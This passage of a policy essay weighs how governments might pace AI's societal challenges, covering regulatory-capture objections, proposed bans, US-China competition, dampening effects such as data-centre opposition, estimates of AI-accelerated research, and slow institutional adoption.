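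Critics on several sides reject the plan. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*, meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The worry is reasonable because a large company can pay for evaluators and withstand months of delay more easily than a small one. But a rule can benefit Anthropic and still reduce the government's load, so the objection is mainly a reason to write the rule carefully. For instance, the rule could apply only above a high level of capability, and the government could pay for the evaluators.

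Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. A ban would prevent more of the dangers than a short wait would, but officials would have to define and police the forbidden systems, and people would lose whatever cures and other benefits those systems might have brought. If a temporary pause ended on a single date, several companies could also release new models together, and the government would again have to deal with them all at once.

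Competition with China may be the hardest obstacle. Bengio and colleagues note that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its own developers if it thinks others won't do the same. Cunningham and colleagues add that during a rapid acceleration a small lead in skill could turn into a large lead in power, which makes it riskier to wait alone. The two governments were able to discuss AI in Shenzhen, but they published no method for checking even their agreement on military decisions. An agreement on pace would need inspectors or technical monitoring, which is presumably why the July letter included a request for tools.

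At the September meeting, Trump backed rapid expansion of data centres despite local opposition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### What could slow AI's effects without a policy

Local opposition is already slowing some data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. Falling share prices could have a similar effect by making it harder for AI companies to raise money. Both are dampening loops, in which AI's side effects slow AI itself, and maps of crises usually omit them.

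AI may also not yet be speeding up its own development enough for progress to keep accelerating without extra people or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that this would require AI to raise research output by 15% for each additional point on an index that combines many tests of AI ability. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above a model from early 2025. Over roughly the same period, engineers at Anthropic came to report that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. To reach 15%, AI would have had to make them more than nine times as productive.

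The fourfold figure comes from the engineers' own impressions and is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so a past average can't show how close the threshold is now. Challenges can also arrive together without runaway progress. AI advanced quickly in 2025 and 2026 with growing staff and computing power, and that was enough to fill the November log.

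Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, that how fast AI advances will matter less than how fast people and organisations change. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. But a hospital or a bank has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and settle who is liable before a new capability makes much difference. If they are right, many challenges will arrive over years, even if AI advances quickly. They favour reforming institutions and think society's ability to withstand shocks is the most neglected defence.

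Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. Both can be true because an employee can start using a chatbot in a minute, while a firm takes years to reorganise around it.

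Slow adoption gives the most protection against challenges that depend on millions of people changing what they do, such as mass unemployment, and little against those that a few people can cause. A criminal group can use AI to attack a water company without retraining a workforce, and a leader planning to seize power needs only the systems that control the weapons. The emergencies with the shortest deadlines could therefore arrive as soon as expected, even if slower changes were delayed. Fewer challenges would then overlap, but leaders would have no more time to respond to the fastest ones.

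The response also depends on how slowly organisations change, which Cunningham and colleagues call institutional inertia. They suggest that regulators, courts and democratic procedures might fall behind if capabilities accelerated. A political elite might gain a temporary surge of power and use it to capture those institutions before they caught up. They also think the costs of adjustment may be higher when change is faster, as some economists believe happened when Chinese imports destroyed American factory jobs faster than workers could find new ones. The paper offers these as possibilities and doesn't estimate them.

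Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument and the worry about inertia both start from the fact that organisations change slowly. A bank that takes five years to adopt AI delays the job losses its regulators must deal with, but a regulator that is equally slow to adopt AI, or to hire people who understand it, stays at its old capacity while attackers improve. A government could use the time it gains from slow adoption by companies to help its regulators adapt faster.
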